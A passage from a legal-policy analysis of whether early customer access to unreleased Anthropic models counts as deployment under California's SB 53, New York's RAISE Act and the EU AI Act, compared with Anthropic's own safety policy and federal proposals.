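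Anthropic would have a good practical argument for reading the exception broadly. Under a narrow reading, it would have to publish a report on an unannounced model before the first customer tried it, which would make confidential trials almost impossible. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their reports, but they must normally describe what they removed and why. The requirement to give a release date also suggests that lawmakers were thinking of a launch.

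However, the legislature directed that the law be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which include giving the public timely information about catastrophic risk. A court could therefore read the exception narrowly, to protect only access that helps Anthropic understand or improve the model. The broad reading seems better for a trial of a few days, because customers in that time mostly find out what the model can do, but it is much less convincing for a trial of several weeks.

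### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it closer to California's SB 53. It adopted that law's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

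As introduced on 6 January, the amending bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" in the same words as SB 53, with the same exception. It also makes the transparency report due at the same time as SB 53 does. Any dispute over a customer's primary purpose would therefore be much the same in both states, although New York's courts could decide it differently.

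New York adds a duty that can begin before deployment. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. If a New York law firm is trying out a model, the model is arguably operating there, even if the trial isn't a deployment. This matters little for Anthropic, which would have to file anyway to offer its released frontier models in New York. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

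The duties stay with Anthropic when another company builds on Claude. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Cursor also trains its own models and could become a frontier developer if one of them passed the computing threshold, but that would not make it responsible for Claude.

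### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and they depend on when a provider places a model on the market. Article 3 defines this as the first time the provider makes the model available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying the model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The definition has no minimum number of customers, and a free trial can count.

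The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets placing a model on the market to include offering it through an API, a cloud service or another company's application. This also includes using the model in a provider's internal processes, if these are essential for providing a product or service to others. A provider's own staff could therefore trigger the duties by using a model before any customer has it. Anthropic's engineers used prerelease versions of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for software migrations, though it is debatable whether that work was essential to the service Anthropic sells.

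Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. This doesn't settle the status of early access, because the dispute is over whether early access places the model on the market. Anthropic could argue that a private trial is testing that happens before that point. A regulator could reply that a customer using the model for its own business has already received it for use in a commercial activity. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing in terms of AI systems, meaning finished applications, so it is unclear how this applies to a model that an engineer tries on real code.

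The testers' location matters as well. If only American companies try a model in the United States, it hasn't reached the EU market. But Lovable, one of the early testers of Opus 4.6, is Swedish.

Once a provider places a model on the market, it must have technical documentation ready for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, mitigate its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Since training comes before customer trials, Anthropic would normally have to notify the Commission before any customer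 had the model.

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic said it intended to sign. Signatories commit to completing a full systemic risk assessment and writing a Safety and Security Model Report for the EU's AI Office before they place a model with systemic risk on the market. METR (2025) published a sample framework showing how such an assessment could work. In it, the developer identifies a model's risks, decides whether each one and the overall risk are acceptable, and if not, adds safeguards and reassesses them.

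If early access by a European company counts as placing a model on the market, Anthropic would have to finish this process before the trial began. That would be stricter than version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer requires a completed report on each model before outsiders use it. But the Model Report goes to the AI Office, so the public might not learn about the model any sooner.

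### Three cases

Suppose Anthropic has an unreleased model large enough for all three laws to apply. In the first case, Anthropic lets a coding company's engineers test it privately for a week. In the second, the company offers it to its own users before launch, as Anthropic's partners did in 2023. In the third, Anthropic sells it to a list of approved organisations and has no plans to open it to the public. The EU column assumes that the company, its users or the approved organisations are in the EU.

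| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | What the parties would dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test for a week | Probably not deployment | Unclear | Whether a commercial customer's trial is testing or supply |
| Offered to the company's users before launch | Deployment | On the market | Whether a public beta can be mainly an evaluation |
| Paid restricted release | Deployment | On the market | Whether the approved organisations are mainly testers |

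In the first case, Anthropic would not owe a transparency report in either state until launch, but it would still have to follow its published framework and report critical incidents. Anthropic's position could be weaker if the company used the model's code in its live product during the week, particularly if Anthropic had encouraged it.

The second case, in which a company offers the model to its app's users, is the easiest to decide. People who ask an app a question usually want an answer, and few are there to evaluate the model. The fact that Anthropic learns from their reactions would be a weak argument that the access was for evaluation in an app as open as Poe was in 2023. Anthropic would therefore have to publish its report by the day the users got the model. If the company offered the model without permission, Anthropic could fairly reply that it had made the model available only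 for evaluation. The Claude model that briefly appeared in Cursor's menu in July 2026 might have been a mistake of this kind.

The state laws differ most from the Responsible Scaling Policy in the third case, because the policy depends on whether a model is "publicly deployed". Under the laws, deployment requires neither public access nor payment, though payment suggests that customers want the model for their own work. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced Project Glasswing, which would be on time if deployment began that day. Earlier customers had already had the model for weeks, so whether the card was on time under SB 53 depends on whether they were mainly evaluating the model.

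### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic handles its legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Introducing it in December 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would cover SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In a footnote to version 3.4 of that policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions of "this or similar terms" in separate compliance frameworks. SB 53's much more specific definition covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways.

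The two documents also cover different dangers. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks, which the policy's capability thresholds leave out. By July 2026, Anthropic had added "harmful manipulation" to the description in its Transparency Hub. METR's sample framework for the EU Code has the same category, so Anthropic probably added it with European rules in mind.

Neither the December announcement nor the Transparency Hub defines deployment. The footnote's only example is risk, so it doesn't show that Anthropic gives "deploy" one meaning in the policy and another in the framework. The statutory definition applies either way, and Anthropic can't narrow it by writing its own. A customer's access can therefore be deployment in California even if Anthropic doesn't consider the model "publicly deployed" under its policy.

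Breaking the compliance framework is also more serious than breaking the policy. In California, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic committed in its framework to a risk assessment before any outside use, skipping it for early customers could be a violation even if their trial didn't count as deployment. Breaking the policy carries no such penalty, but SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That could apply to Anthropic's public statements about the policy.

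### What Anthropic proposes for future laws

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, is a set of proposals mainly for the US federal government. It would require a system card when a developer deploys a model "for general access" and the model is materially more capable, or has materially weaker safeguards, than earlier ones. This is narrower than SB 53, since neither early access nor a restricted release would require a card.

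Anthropic proposed that regular risk reports, due at least every six months, cover all models "the developer serves externally", as well as much riskier internal ones. A restricted model would therefore appear in a report, though possibly months after customers first used it. "Serves externally" is broader than "publicly deployed", the term in Anthropic's own policy, which shows that the company can distinguish general access from any outside use when it wants to.

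Elsewhere in the proposal, Anthropic wrote that outsiders with "pre-deployment access" to models, including versions with fewer safeguards, would have to protect that access in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. The term "pre-deployment access" implies that an outsider can use a model before Anthropic considers it deployed. It may refer mainly to safety evaluators, but Anthropic applied the rule to "any third party" whose access could be misused, which could include an early customer.

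Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's proposal. Those measures might not require a report on a restricted model when its first customer got access. A federal law modelled on the proposal could therefore remove a protection that SB 53 already provides.

### Who could settle the question

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Its FAQ describes APIs and cloud services but doesn't mention private trials before launch. The Commission bases its enforcement on its published guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

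Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider every year whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". SB 53 doesn't require it to review the definition of "deploy". New York's new office has broader powers to write rules, so it could explain how the exception applies to customers' trials.

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so a competitor or member of the public can't ask a court to decide whether a customer's trial was deployment. A California court could also have to decide this if an employee sued over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation.
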